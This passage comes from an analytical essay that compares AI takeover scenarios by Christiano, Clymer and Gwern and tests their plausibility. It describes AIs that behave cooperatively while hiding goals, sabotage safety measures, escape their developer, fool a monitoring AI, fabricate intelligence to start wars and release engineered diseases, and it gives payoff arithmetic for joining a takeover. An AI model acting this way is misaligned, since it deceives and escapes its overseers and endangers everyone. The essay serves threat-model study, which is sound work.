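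The plot also depends on no AI exposing it. A reader asked why an inspection AI would not expose it to earn a large reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to look harmless to people even after other systems had pointed out every possible catch. It might involve tiny machines or interacting software whose behaviour only an AI could predict. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations. The systems do not have to be allies. The marketing AIs of McDonald's and Burger King still compete for customers, but if many systems score well in a world where people see only good news, they will tend to bring that world about, whether or not they agree to.

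### Dependence in place of weapons

In Christiano's stories, human dependence on AI largely replaces the weapons that AI uses in other stories to defeat people who resist and frighten the rest out of trying. People who want to resist need communications, transport, intelligence and police, all of which AI systems run. People who consider switching the systems off know they risk losing food supplies, income and national defence at the same time.

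Christiano told Filan that people could not simply take the work back from AI systems, because nobody else could do it nearly as well and people might find out too late that things were going badly. In a world of, say, 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, the AI systems could seize the machinery that people would have used to reassign the work.

In most cases, he did not expect the two sides to fight a war. He pictured a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never have any effect, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible. He thought violence was more likely if people resisted strongly, but that they would lose that fight too, because by default AI systems would already be running most of the armies that mattered.

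Dependence on technology is not by itself enough for an AI takeover. During Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), an audience member suggested that a power grid failure would already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano found this plausible, but he was talking about a particular class of AI systems that wanted to disempower people. He thought people would probably have been all right if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had turned against them at that time.

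A grid failure can kill people without giving anyone control. To take over, AI systems would have to keep essential services running and decide who gets them, or survive a collapse better than people do. The cascade in Part II assumes the second, but Christiano did not explain how the systems would keep their own data centres running while the economy around them collapsed.

### The argument about robot armies

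Shulman complained in a comment that *What failure looks like* led readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. Christiano agreed that the Vox article had got his view wrong. He had used "influence" to mean power in general, with control of the military as a central example. But he expected failure soon after it became possible, which would be before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He also worried that talk of a war would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only buy time.

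Shulman accepted that AI systems could use other methods, and could act earlier against a divided humanity. He still wanted readers to understand that this leads to AI control of the means of coercive force. Christiano conceded that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement, but he stood by the example of military leaders who find that their orders have no effect.

Christiano thought robot armies were important in Part II but not a short-term concern in Part I. Even after people had lost their way, they could probably build systems that really avoided killing anyone. A robot takeover would still follow, perhaps a year or so later, depending on how early alignment had gone wrong.

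Shulman and Christiano agreed on most of the events but disagreed about which ones a writer should emphasise. In Christiano's account, people lose control of the economy before AI becomes militarily superior to a united humanity, so a government that watched only for that superiority would react too late. Military automation still matters, because an army that ignores orders can remove human control long before it could win a war against everyone.

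Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned whether Part II needed a robot army. She could easily imagine an AI that took control mostly through persuasion and eliminated people later as an afterthought, with humans doing most of any fighting. Shulman could imagine a takeover that succeeded only in some countries. AI systems might seize the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's remained under human control. Whether AI then controlled the future would depend on whether Japan could hold out.

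### Would the AIs police one another?

Ngo questioned the collapse itself. The systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should have an incentive to police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared them to world leaders. Society might already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely.

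Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, replied that a catastrophe might eventually gain AI systems influence faster or more surely than working within the rules. The systems might expect people to take back the power they had lost, or to hand over even more in a crisis. He also doubted that simultaneous coups needed much coordination, since many Chinese commanders had become warlords in the same period. He suggested that today's leaders don't attempt coups because a coup would give them little they don't already have.

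Ngo then narrowed the objection to whether enough systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually become that powerful. Ngo thought they probably would, but said the outcome also depended on how many systems were mostly aligned, how willing they were to take risks and whether attack was easier than defence.

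Dai also pointed out that mutual policing might not save people. If AI systems expected to gain most of the universe without causing a collapse, they would have no reason to cause one, and he thought humanity would lose almost as much as if they had. The objection is therefore stronger against a sudden collapse than against a permanent loss of control.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano compared an AI takeover to a revolt or coup, with two possible equilibria, or states in which no one gains by acting differently alone. In one, each AI behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel. In the other, each AI rebels because it expects the others to do the same.

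A simple calculation shows when a system would do better by joining a takeover. Suppose that a loyal system keeps influence worth *s* if the takeover fails, a rebel system gets *w* if it succeeds, and any system on the losing side gets nothing. If a system estimates the chance of success at *p*, joining is better when *pw* > (1 − *p*)*s*, or *p* > *s*/(*s* + *w*). A system that would have the same influence after a takeover (*w* = *s*) needs better than even odds. One that would have four times as much (*w* = 4*s*) needs just over 20%. These payoffs are invented for illustration, but they show that Ngo's point and Christiano's are compatible. Influential systems with little to gain need better odds before they join. But if systems with more to gain rebel first, they raise the other systems' estimates of *p*.

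Christiano described several ways that estimate could rise. A war would make it harder for people to notice and correct bad behaviour. A few systems might start acting strangely, making human control look weaker and encouraging others to follow. Systems might also tell one another that it was time to act. If a joint takeover were easier, fewer rebels would be needed to start it.

Christiano's argument depends on the most capable systems sharing the same fault. A takeover becomes possible for all of them at once, so systems that behaved well for the same reason could also stop at the same time. If many of the monitors were aligned, they would keep opposing a takeover even if they expected it to succeed, and Ngo's policing would be much more likely to work.

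Another audience member asked whether AI systems might first take over a single country, such as North Korea. Christiano said he would be surprised by anything that extreme, but he expected smaller failures if some systems wanted only brief control of their own rewards. Those failures would be useful evidence. But if developers simply trained later systems not to repeat them, the systems might learn that misbehaviour works only on a scale too large for people to correct.

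### How much integration the stories need

The amount of integration in these stories depends on how fast AI improves. For the 2021 story, Christiano guessed that the transition from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, when AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow, would take between 3 and 30 years. He centred the story on about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster transition would be much scarier and a much slower one would give people time to solve the problems. In his discussion with Filan, his best guess was that it would take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might expect this to take only a month.

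In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected the same basic problems to appear inside one AI laboratory if progress were too fast for broad deployment. Systems there could still pursue bad measures or seek influence over their successors. But people outside would not yet depend on them, so the AI would need another source of the power that dependence gives it in his slower stories. It might win over officials, as Agent-5 does, use weapons, or hack into other people's computers.

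A misaligned AI with different goals might also need less integration. The machines in the 2021 story want good reports, so they have to corrupt the whole system of sensors. A treacherous AI, which behaves well in training to get power it can use later, would only need to stop people from reclaiming the resources it controls. Christiano thought that failure would then usually come somewhat earlier, when people had automated less of the world.

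Christiano also thought a much messier version of the 2021 story was likely, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft and the institutions that should correct them break down far sooner.

In the 2023 talk, Christiano still thought the most likely route to catastrophe began with very broad deployment of AI. AI systems would write most code, run factories, do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and fight any war. He now presented reward hacking (getting a good score by corrupting the measurement) and hidden goals as two motives that could lead to the same takeover. He also paid much more attention to how separate systems might come to act together, which the 2019 post had mostly attributed to shocks and cascades. He called these outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the "tens of percent".

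Christiano did not treat broad deployment as a failure in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually take over, but people don't let them reach that position until they have good reason to be confident that the systems won't try. He also did not treat broad deployment as strictly necessary for takeover risk, and told the audience that they could remove almost any of the factors he described and some risk would remain.

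## Clymer's two-year story: control of one company, then war and rebuilding

Unlike Christiano's machines, the AI in Clymer's story acts before people depend on it. It secretly takes control of the company that made it and spreads to computers elsewhere. Then it wrecks human civilisation until its hidden industry can outgrow what is left.

### Out of the company

The story begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Their developer builds a far more capable successor, U3, through self-improvement loops in which AI helps train better AI. U3 soon automates the company's research and development. Some people worry that it may be misaligned and that nobody can follow its internal thought processes, but their warnings have little effect because the developer faces intense commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 acts cooperative while developing its own goals. Once it is superintelligent,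 it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures.

So far this is close to *AI 2027*. The plots diverge once the AI is able to leave its data centres. Agent-5 stays there, while U3 spreads around the world, to rival nations and to rogue networks that run independently of any government or company.

The copies abroad give U3 computing power that its developer doesn't control and make it much harder to switch off. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can shut Agent-4 down because every copy runs on the company's own machines. If U3 is also running in a rival country, the American government can't end the danger by cutting the power at home. It would have to convince the rival to give up a system it may see as its best hope of keeping up.

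In Clymer's story, U3 spreads after it controls the systems that staff would search for signs of an escape. This partly addresses the worry in *AI 2027* that somebody would notice if an AI got out. But the people who run computers in other countries don't rely on those systems, so U3 must also hide from them or persuade them to keep quiet.

| Stage | Granted | Seized | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | Research and development | The company's infrastructure and its safety measures | Nothing needed |
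| Spread abroad | Computers in rival states, if their owners know what they are running | Computers whose owners don't know | Rogue networks of copies |
| War | Nothing needed | Governments' trust in their intelligence, through fabricated reports | Nothing needed |
| Disease | Nothing needed | Laboratories and supplies, if U3 gets them by deception | Engineered pathogens |
| Rebuilding | Work by people who know they are helping an AI | Work by people whom U3 has deceived | Hidden industrial bases |

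The first column has far fewer entries than it did for *AI 2027*. The important grant comes early, when the developer hands its own research over to AI. The later stages of the takeover could succeed even in a country that had kept AI out of its army, ministries and most of its factories.

### Other people's armies

U3 has to neutralise human resistance but has no army of its own, so it starts a conventional war between major powers by fabricating intelligence. The soldiers and commanders in such a war can all be human, as long as they believe what their intelligence services tell them.

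In Christiano's 2019 post, a war helps the AI by chance, while U3 causes one deliberately. The AIs in *AI 2027* also exploit each country's fear of the other, but to get weapons and authority. Clymer's story requires less integration than either, because the AI benefits from the damage the armies do to each other and never has to command them.

Fabricated intelligence is a less reliable tool than a drone fleet, though, because governments compare satellite pictures, intercepted messages and reports from agents, and leaders can telephone each other. U3 would have to make several of these sources agree, probably in more than one country. Copies of itself in rival states would help.

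U3 would also have to keep the war conventional, because major powers have nuclear weapons and a nuclear exchange could destroy the power stations and data centres it runs on. An AI may predict leaders well enough to start a war between them, but keeping that war from escalating is harder, since each side's next move depends on accidents and on frightened people with incomplete information. An AI as cautious as Agent-5 would have good reason to avoid starting such a war.

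### Could U3 have mirror life in time?

After the war begins, U3 releases fast-spreading engineered diseases, and society collapses worldwide. Some of the pathogens are mirror life, which is the least certain physical step in the plot.

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. None is known to exist, and evolution can't turn ordinary life into mirror life, because evolution works in small steps and everything would have to reverse at once.

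In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had themselves hoped to create them in the long term, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was major. They worried that a mirror bacterium could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat it. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

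They also judged that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. That puts it at the end of 2034 or later, while the takeover in Clymer's story starts in early 2025 and lasts about two years.

Most later estimates make U3's schedule look even less likely. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) describes a meeting of experts that the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired in January 2025. It reports some consensus that mirror organisms were at least decades away, although the experts would not rule out a breakthrough. They noted that nobody understands how to turn biological molecules into a working cell that copies itself, even with ordinary molecules. DeMarco, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, gives researchers' estimate as ten to 30 years and about half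 a billion dollars. Tom Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, gives the same range of years if current trends continue. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, think scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria within the next few decades.

These estimates overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. Ireland took his range from the technical report that accompanied the 2024 warning. Vaughn Cooper signed that warning, as did Patrick Yizhi Cai and Greg Winter, who were both at the British meeting.

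News from 2026 points to a shorter timeline for mirror life. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell announced in July that has only seven chromosomes but fed, grew and replicated. George Church, a geneticist who signed the 2024 warning, drew attention to it and to his own laboratory's work on getting cells to build proteins from non-standard parts. According to Internazionale, AI is speeding the field up further, and what had looked possible within 15 years may arrive sooner. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also lists AI among the factors bringing mirror life closer. Neither article says by how much. SpudCell is made of ordinary molecules, and Internazionale still considers mirror life a remote prospect with existing technology. Cooper and Sweere's primer, published three months after SpudCell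 was announced, says that nobody has yet assembled a living organism from either ordinary or mirror-image molecules.

The estimates are for human scientists, and U3 is supposed to be far better than they are. If it had the whole two years, it would have to work at least five times as fast as the most optimistic of these forecasts, and 15 times as fast as a forecast of 30 years. But U3 becomes superintelligent only partway through the story, so it has less time. With one year, it would have to work ten to 30 times as fast. Even ten times is twice the speed-up that Kokotajlo guessed for converting factories.

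Money alone would close part of the gap. The forecasts describe a field in which, Ireland reports, the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is trying to make mirror bacteria. A secret project with half a billion dollars and a single aim would go faster than that even without an AI, and an AI that controlled a leading technology company might well find the money. Better predictions could also help it avoid many failed experiments, but it would still have to run the rest. Cells take time to grow, and an unexpected result can send the work back to an earlier stage. Cooper and Sweere write that breakthroughs can shrink major obstacles, while steps that look simple can turn out to be surprisingly hard. Human experts can't say in advance which steps these are, so nobody can say how much of the decade is thinking that U3 could do quickly.

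U3 can seize a company's computers because they already exist, but it would have to create a mirror organism as a weapon, through people or machines in a laboratory. That gives human institutions a chance to stop it by means unrelated to AI. Adamala and colleagues recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to make mirror organisms, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of some of the materials. They wanted to leave many difficult, slow and expensive steps in the way of anyone who tried. Several American funders have since ruled out paying for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had put one in place.

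Research on the component molecules of mirror life continues because they may make longer-lasting medicines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, support that research but conclude that the risks of whole mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. Others want less fixed limits on research. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* quotes the molecular biologist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror components and calls for more dialogue. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026), a report on two symposia in Japan, favours evidence-based safety rules and open discussion with society. So an AI could find some of the parts in legitimate laboratories, but it would still have to assemble them.

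### Would it do what the plot needs?

U3 needs a disease that brings society down quickly, but the scientists mainly fear an organism that would settle in soil, water and living hosts, spread from place to place and prove almost impossible to remove. Such an organism could be worse than a pandemic in the long run but still too slow for a military plan. Cooper and Sweere expect the first mirror microbes to be fragile and able to survive only in strict laboratory conditions, although they think later versions could overcome this. They also expect that mirror bacteria would often grow slowly, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. But they think animals, travellers and ocean currents could carry mirror bacteria around the world as fast as other bacteria.

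It is also uncertain how many people would fall ill. The experts at the British meeting said that a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules might hide it from the immune system but also keep it from harming its host in the usual ways, and they did not know which effect would be stronger. Cooper and Sweere reply, in effect, that it would not need the usual ways, because a microbe that keeps growing inside the body can do harm by sheer numbers. They compare the likely immune failure to two rare inherited disorders, each of which disables part of the immune system and kills 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. They expect mirror bacteria to evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables, but call the comparison imperfect.

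Imperiale and Casadevall found some evidence that the body would not be completely defenceless. A few ordinary bacteria have capsules that contain reversed amino acids, and a vaccine against one of these capsules produced antibodies. Imperiale and Casadevall still thought it unwise to rely on this kind of response for survival. The evidence on drugs conflicts. Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics to keep working, while Ireland reports early computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which suggest that few existing antibiotics would. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who worked on the simulations, has asked for laboratory tests of the immune question that would not require making a mirror organism.

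Clymer's plot does not depend entirely on the answers, because mirror life is only one of U3's weapons. If it failed or came too late, U3 would still have other engineered diseases. But immune systems would at least partly recognise those diseases, and survivors could develop resistance. Buterin's air filters and early warnings would also slow an ordinary airborne disease. U3 would then be much more likely to kill a great many people than to keep governments from ever recovering, which the plot requires. If U3 could rely less on mirror life, it would have to achieve more through the war and what it does afterwards.

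### Human hands in place of robots

U3 prepares hidden industrial bases before the collapse. Afterwards, it uses these bases and its recruited human collaborators to outpace what remains of human governments, and it eventually confines the few surviving humans to managed environments.

In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 builds an economy big enough to overpower humanity at full strength before it starts killing. U3 weakens humanity first, so a much smaller industry can win. If the hidden bases started with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity and doubled every year, the rate that *AI 2027* gives for its economic zones, they would need about ten years to match human industry that stayed the same size. They would need a little over three if war and disease first destroyed 99% of human industry. The starting size and the depth of the collapse are invented for the example, but any 99% collapse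 saves between six and seven doublings.

The doubling time is probably too short. Unlike the zones in *AI 2027*, U3's bases would lose their outside suppliers in the collapse. They could scavenge machines, which disease leaves intact, but unmaintained equipment soon starts to decay. U3 would also have to hide the bases beforehand. A workshop is easy to disguise as a normal business, but a base that could make its own chips and generators would need large deliveries and a lot of electricity, which might raise suspicion. Smaller bases would be easier to hide but would start with less industrial capacity.

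The collaborators allow U3 to attack without a robot economy. People can already repair pumps, drive lorries and strip parts from an abandoned factory, so U3 doesn't have to wait for robots that can. They needn't all be experts, because U3 could coach them by phone, as the AI in *AI 2027* does, wherever its communications still worked. Recruits also have more reason to cooperate after a collapse, when U3 may be the only employer with food and medicine.

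But if mirror bacteria spread through the wild, they could also infect U3's collaborators and the crops that feed them. Adamala and colleagues doubted that countermeasures could protect whole ecosystems, though they thought some might give limited local protection. This limit would hurt governments more than U3, because a government has to protect a whole population and its farmland, while U3 needs to protect only enough people to run its bases. Even a small sealed settlement would be hard to keep safe, since Cooper and Sweere expect that drugs might work poorly in patients whose immune systems can't help. If U3 lost most of its collaborators before it had robots, nobody would be left to repair its power supply.

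The managed environments at the end of the story would make sense in such a world. People who can't live safely outside have to stay in shelters with filtered air and clean food, and whoever runs the shelters can set the terms. U3 could put survivors to work or just keep them there, and would need few guards either way.

U3 leaves some people alive and has human helpers, so it doesn't have to be self-sufficient when it attacks. But it must either become self-sufficient later or keep its collaborators alive and willing to help for as long as it needs them. They might stop helping once they learned that U3 had caused the collapse.

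## Gwern's Clippy: takeover by an AI nobody deployed

Clippy starts with almost none of the trust that Clymer's U3 gets from its developer, which lets U3 do the company's research. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy begins as HQU, an experimental model at the technology company MoogleBook. The researcher training it has no plans to release it. He starts the run one evening because a reviewer wants error bars on his results, then goes out drinking.

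AI is regulated in the story. An international agreement, the Taipei Entente, requires anyone planning a run above 50,000 petaflop-days to get an ethics board's approval and give a month's notice. (A petaflop-day is the work of a machine that does a million billion operations a second for a day.) The researcher's run is below the limit, so he doesn't have to tell anybody.

### From one training run to a billion devices

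| Time | Granted | Seized | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night | Live internet access for training | The computer behind a badly built website | Nothing |
| Friday and Saturday | Nothing | Cryptocurrency, and rented computers whose owners think the customer is human | Nothing |
| Sunday | Nothing | About a billion devices and another half a billion dollars | Nothing |
| Monday | Nothing | Drones and social media accounts | Nothing |
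| Tuesday to Thursday | Nothing | A private supercomputer | Nothing, though the stolen machines train a successor |
| Rest of the month | Nothing | Missiles | Custom hardware and nanomachines |

At about three in the morning, HQU suddenly becomes more capable. It starts to understand itself as an agent in a world and works out that its reward, the score that training pushes it to raise, is only software on a computer. An AI that controlled the computer could set the score as high as it liked. After reading an old web page about a treacherous AI called Clippy, HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being that kind of AI. Because the imagined reward is so large, even this tiny chance shifts its behaviour towards what Clippy would do. HQU then treats its behaviour as more evidence that it is Clippy.

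It breaks into one of the live websites it is training on and copies itself to the computer behind it without setting off an alarm. On Friday it finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency worth a few billion dollars, creates coins for itself and sells them. It uses the proceeds to rent computers, and by Sunday it is spending several hundred million dollars at a rate of $50 million an hour. The money would last less than a day, but the Linux flaw then gives it a billion devices for free. After that it is practically impossible to delete, because some infected machine will always survive.

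On Monday another AI, LevAIthan, which runs in an American national laboratory, notices strange patterns in the markets and on social media. Its builders have split it into many sub-models, each less capable than a person, which have to communicate in language that people can read and check. This makes it safe but very slow. In its eventual summary, it tells the laboratory's managers to "push the big red button now". They have no authority to push any button, so they restart the analysis. Meanwhile Clippy targets the laboratory with hijacked drones, bomb threats and lawsuits. The laboratory's own failsafes then blow the cables that supply LevAIthan with power and data. The emergency services think this is an environmentalist attack, and their response keeps anyone from repairing the machine.

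Ngo hoped that AI systems would have reason to police one another. In Gwern's story, one tries but loses because the checks that keep it trustworthy also make it too slow. HQU's training run was only about a hundredth the size of LevAIthan's.

People identify the network of hijacked machines on Wednesday and begin to shut down parts of the internet on Thursday. By then, about a week after the escape, the successor, Clippy2, is ready. It matches the best humans at almost everything and outperforms them at most things.

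Gwern estimates that Clippy used about 100,000 times as much computing in that week as HQU's original run. His arithmetic is roughly right. The original run used 4,096 chips for a day, each at least as powerful as eight ordinary devices. Clippy puts half of its billion devices on research, which over seven days comes to about 107,000 times as much computing. But Clippy doesn't have the devices until Sunday, which leaves only four days and lowers the figure to about 61,000. The plot works with either number.

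### Why Clippy steals and why it hurries

On Sunday, Clippy considers earning money legally, by setting up an outsourcing company or trading shares. It rejects these options because they take time, and every delay reduces its reward. It also thinks that working with people is inefficient. Above all, it wants to make sure that nobody can destroy it, and legal work would achieve that only slowly.

Lost reward is a weak reason for Clippy to hurry. It expects to collect its reward for as long as its computers last, so a few years' delay should matter as little to it as it does to Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. The risk of being destroyed is a better reason.

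That fear leads Clippy to decide against hiding just after the escape, when only one copy of it exists outside MoogleBook. If nobody has noticed the escape, Clippy could improve its odds by working quietly for years or even decades. If somebody has noticed, hiding would give them time to find and delete the only copy. Clippy assumes that its makers kept careful logs and may already be hunting for it, but the researcher is asleep and nobody is looking. Gwern calls the decision Clippy's biggest mistake, though perhaps one that any rational being would make in its position.

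Suppose that hiding succeeds with probability *s* if nobody has noticed and always fails if somebody has, while hurrying succeeds with probability *f* either way. If the chance that somebody has noticed is *q*, hiding is better when (1 − *q*)*s* > *f*. With invented values of 90% for *s* and 60% for *f*, Clippy should hurry only if *q* is more than a third. Clippy is nearly sure that nobody has noticed, but it hurries because it is not completely sure and "the rewards are enormous". This reasoning has a gap, because the size of the reward multiplies both sides equally and so can't settle the question. Clippy would also have to believe that the fast route is almost as safe as the slow one. Even then, a few quiet copies on other machines would have removed most of the danger.

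Much of the story's low integration follows from Clippy's decision to act within days, which means it has to use what it can steal from the world as it is. If it had waited years while people kept giving work, money and machinery to AI, it could have used all of that, and its takeover might have looked more like the one in *AI 2027*.

### A hidden requirement: connectivity

People in the story have given AI almost no integration. Outside its developer's own computers, Clippy has been given only the internet connection it trains with. But the plot also depends on many machines that people have connected for their own convenience. A billion devices run software with the same flaw. Large sums of money can move without a bank that could stop the payment. Remote work is so normal that nobody suspects a customer who appears only on a screen. Drones, including some military ones, take orders through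 online services, and people have left missiles accessible to an intruder.

Connectivity, the degree to which machines, money and weapons can be reached over a network, is a separate factor from integration. A country that banned AI from every job could still have drones that a hacker can steer. An army could also run a powerful AI on computers that nobody can reach from outside. If Clippy had escaped in 1975, it would have found few computers to run on and few weapons it could control.

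So the story has low AI integration and very high connectivity. Clippy can use drones and missiles that have no AI, as long as computers control them. Refusing to give AI systems jobs would not have stopped Clippy, but better software security, stricter identity checks at cloud companies and launch systems with no outside connection might have.

Connectivity also protects Clippy, as dependence on AI protects Christiano's machines. When people shut down parts of the internet on Thursday, the companies that obey regulators go offline, which causes an immediate global recession. Many smaller networks, satellites and radio links keep working, and Clippy keeps using them. Some governments treat the shutdown as an act of war by the West.

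Several readers doubted that this defence would fail. In the comments on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, PoignardAzur argued that people could switch off the main internet exchanges and data centres within minutes, at great cost, and badly limit Clippy's spread. Gwern pointed out that Russia had not managed to cut off the internet in its war in Ukraine, and that the Ukrainian army was using the Starlink satellite network. PoignardAzur answered that Russia was not trying nearly as hard as people would if they faced extinction, and didn't control the cities where the data centres were. That seems right, but people would have to know what they were facing. In the story they find out on Wednesday, after Clippy has spent two days discrediting security researchers and turning the public against one another.

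### Three weeks without builders

Clippy2 arrives at the end of the first week, and by the chapter "1 Month" the missiles are launching. In between, Clippy learns to make physical things. Gwern covers hardware in one clause, in which Clippy2 is already "manufacturing hardware tailored to its own needs". He gives one paragraph to nanomachines, microscopic devices that spread, feed, copy themselves and turn people into "gray goo". Each runs a neural network with about 10,000 parameters, so the swarm can coordinate without Clippy2's attention. He doesn't say who builds the hardware or the first nanomachine. He mentions in passing that Clippy2 can learn to control a robot body within seconds, but he never shows a robot, factory or contractor making anything.

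Clippy launches "the remaining ICBMs" after the fight for Earth is over. It thinks it is probably alone in the universe but is not certain, and it worries about what might come from the stars. The launch therefore seems intended to send something into space, and the word "remaining" suggests that other missiles have already been fired.

One reader had always found this the weakest part of such stories. Even if an AI could work out from published research how to make grey goo, making new things still depends on factories and people to build them. The reader thought an AI might use stolen cryptocurrency to order specialised equipment and have a foothold in the physical world about a month later. But it would have to stay quiet during that month, as in the stealthy plan Clippy rejected, because people might otherwise panic and switch everything off.

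When PoignardAzur made a similar point about robots, Gwern replied that readers kept missing the story's triggered nuclear war and its plagues made from synthetic genomes. He thought he might have to add a section about the tens of thousands of companies that will one day make genomes and other biological products to order. On this account, human technicians would do the first physical work without knowing that an AI had placed the order, which counts as seized access. This explains how Clippy could kill people, but not who makes the new computers.

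### Drexler, Smalley and the machines

The idea behind grey goo comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In 1986 he imagined "molecular assemblers", devices that build things by putting reactive molecules exactly where they should join. If an assembler could build another assembler, their numbers would grow exponentially. Drexler hoped assemblers would make almost anything cheaply and cleanly, but warned that self-copying ones could threaten all life on Earth.

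Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, but that there would be no room for them (the "fat fingers" problem) and atoms would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the letters in which he and Drexler argued about this.

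Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, do precise chemistry without them. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could work, but said it would need water. Living things can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, he argued, so a machine limited to their chemistry couldn't build a radio or a computer memory. He said a machine that worked without water would need an undiscovered kind of chemistry.

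Drexler then described a factory with no enzymes or living cells. Computers would control tiny conveyors and arms that press molecules together in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together with an arm would cause some reaction, but usually the wrong one. He said he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

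Observers disagreed about who had won. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, published the claim that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s.

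Experiments have made much less progress than that. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist, reviewed attempts to build an assembler out of diamond-like materials. One group, which began work in the early 2000s, planned to show that it could build with diamond mechanically, then assemble complex structures, then do so on a large scale, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. titotal considered the field fairly dead by 2023, though a commenter knew of two or three private companies still trying. Another commenter noted that Drexler had deliberately picked diamond as a hard test case, so failure with diamond is weak evidence about whether other materials could work.

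bhauth's blog post *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023) goes further and argues that no self-copying nanomachine could be fundamentally better than life. Without liquid inside, its parts would stick together. Building in diamond needs a high vacuum, which a cell-sized machine couldn't maintain. Controlled reactions need flexible molecules like enzymes, but at normal temperatures these shake too violently for an arm to place anything exactly. A designer who solved each of these problems would end up with something very like a living cell. One commenter objected that bhauth considered one solution at a time, when a designer could change several things together. For example, a system might use biology to grow quickly and dry machinery to make the few products that biology can't.

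It is still unclear whether Drexler's factories are possible in principle, but even his own account does little to support the Clippy story. He expected building them to take a coordinated engineering effort with several stages, each using the tools from the one before. He also said in 2003 that they would contain no swarms of roaming nanobots, so a working factory would not by itself be grey goo. According to titotal, a good simulation of the chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Clippy2 has three weeks, so it could run a huge number of simulations at once but only a few in succession, unless it found a much faster method.

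### If nobody can build them

Gwern thinks that a single virus-sized machine able to take any molecule apart is infeasible. The machines in his story are loosely inspired by networks of living cells, so they are closer to what Smalley thought possible than to what Drexler proposed. Such machines could spread fast, since *E. coli* bacteria can double every 20 minutes with plenty of food. They could also kill people, but if Smalley was right, they could never make a computer chip.

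Clippy would then have a way to kill people but no way to replace them. To get new hardware, it would need existing chip plants and people or robots to run them. It could keep people alive and deceive or pay them, as U3 does with its collaborators, or it could wait until somebody had built enough robots. Either way, the story needs much more integration before it ends. PoignardAzur accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted it would survive long afterwards, when it would have to supply its own power and spare parts. Gwern thought it would need far less electricity than civilisation does and would have plenty of time to solve the problem.

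Clippy could still take control without nanomachines. bhauth explicitly left open other ways for a superintelligent AI to take over societies or kill most people. *For FAI*, an older post that criticises the use of nanotechnology in arguments about AI, expresses complete confidence that an AI smarter than humans could take over by manipulating people and rigging elections. Clippy begins to do this on Monday, when it trains imitations of presidents and other powerful people to find out what will deceive or frighten them.

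titotal's readers argued about how much a failed mechanism should count. One compared it to a passenger who says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are safe, the passenger says that the ship will hit a sandbar. The passenger may be right, but listeners should become at least a little less worried. Another reader answered that the real prediction was sabotage, and the boilers were only one example of how a saboteur might do it. For the general danger of AI, the second reader has a point. For Gwern's timetable, the loss is serious, because nanomachines are the only thing in the story that could plausibly replace human industry within a month.

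### Doubts about the computing

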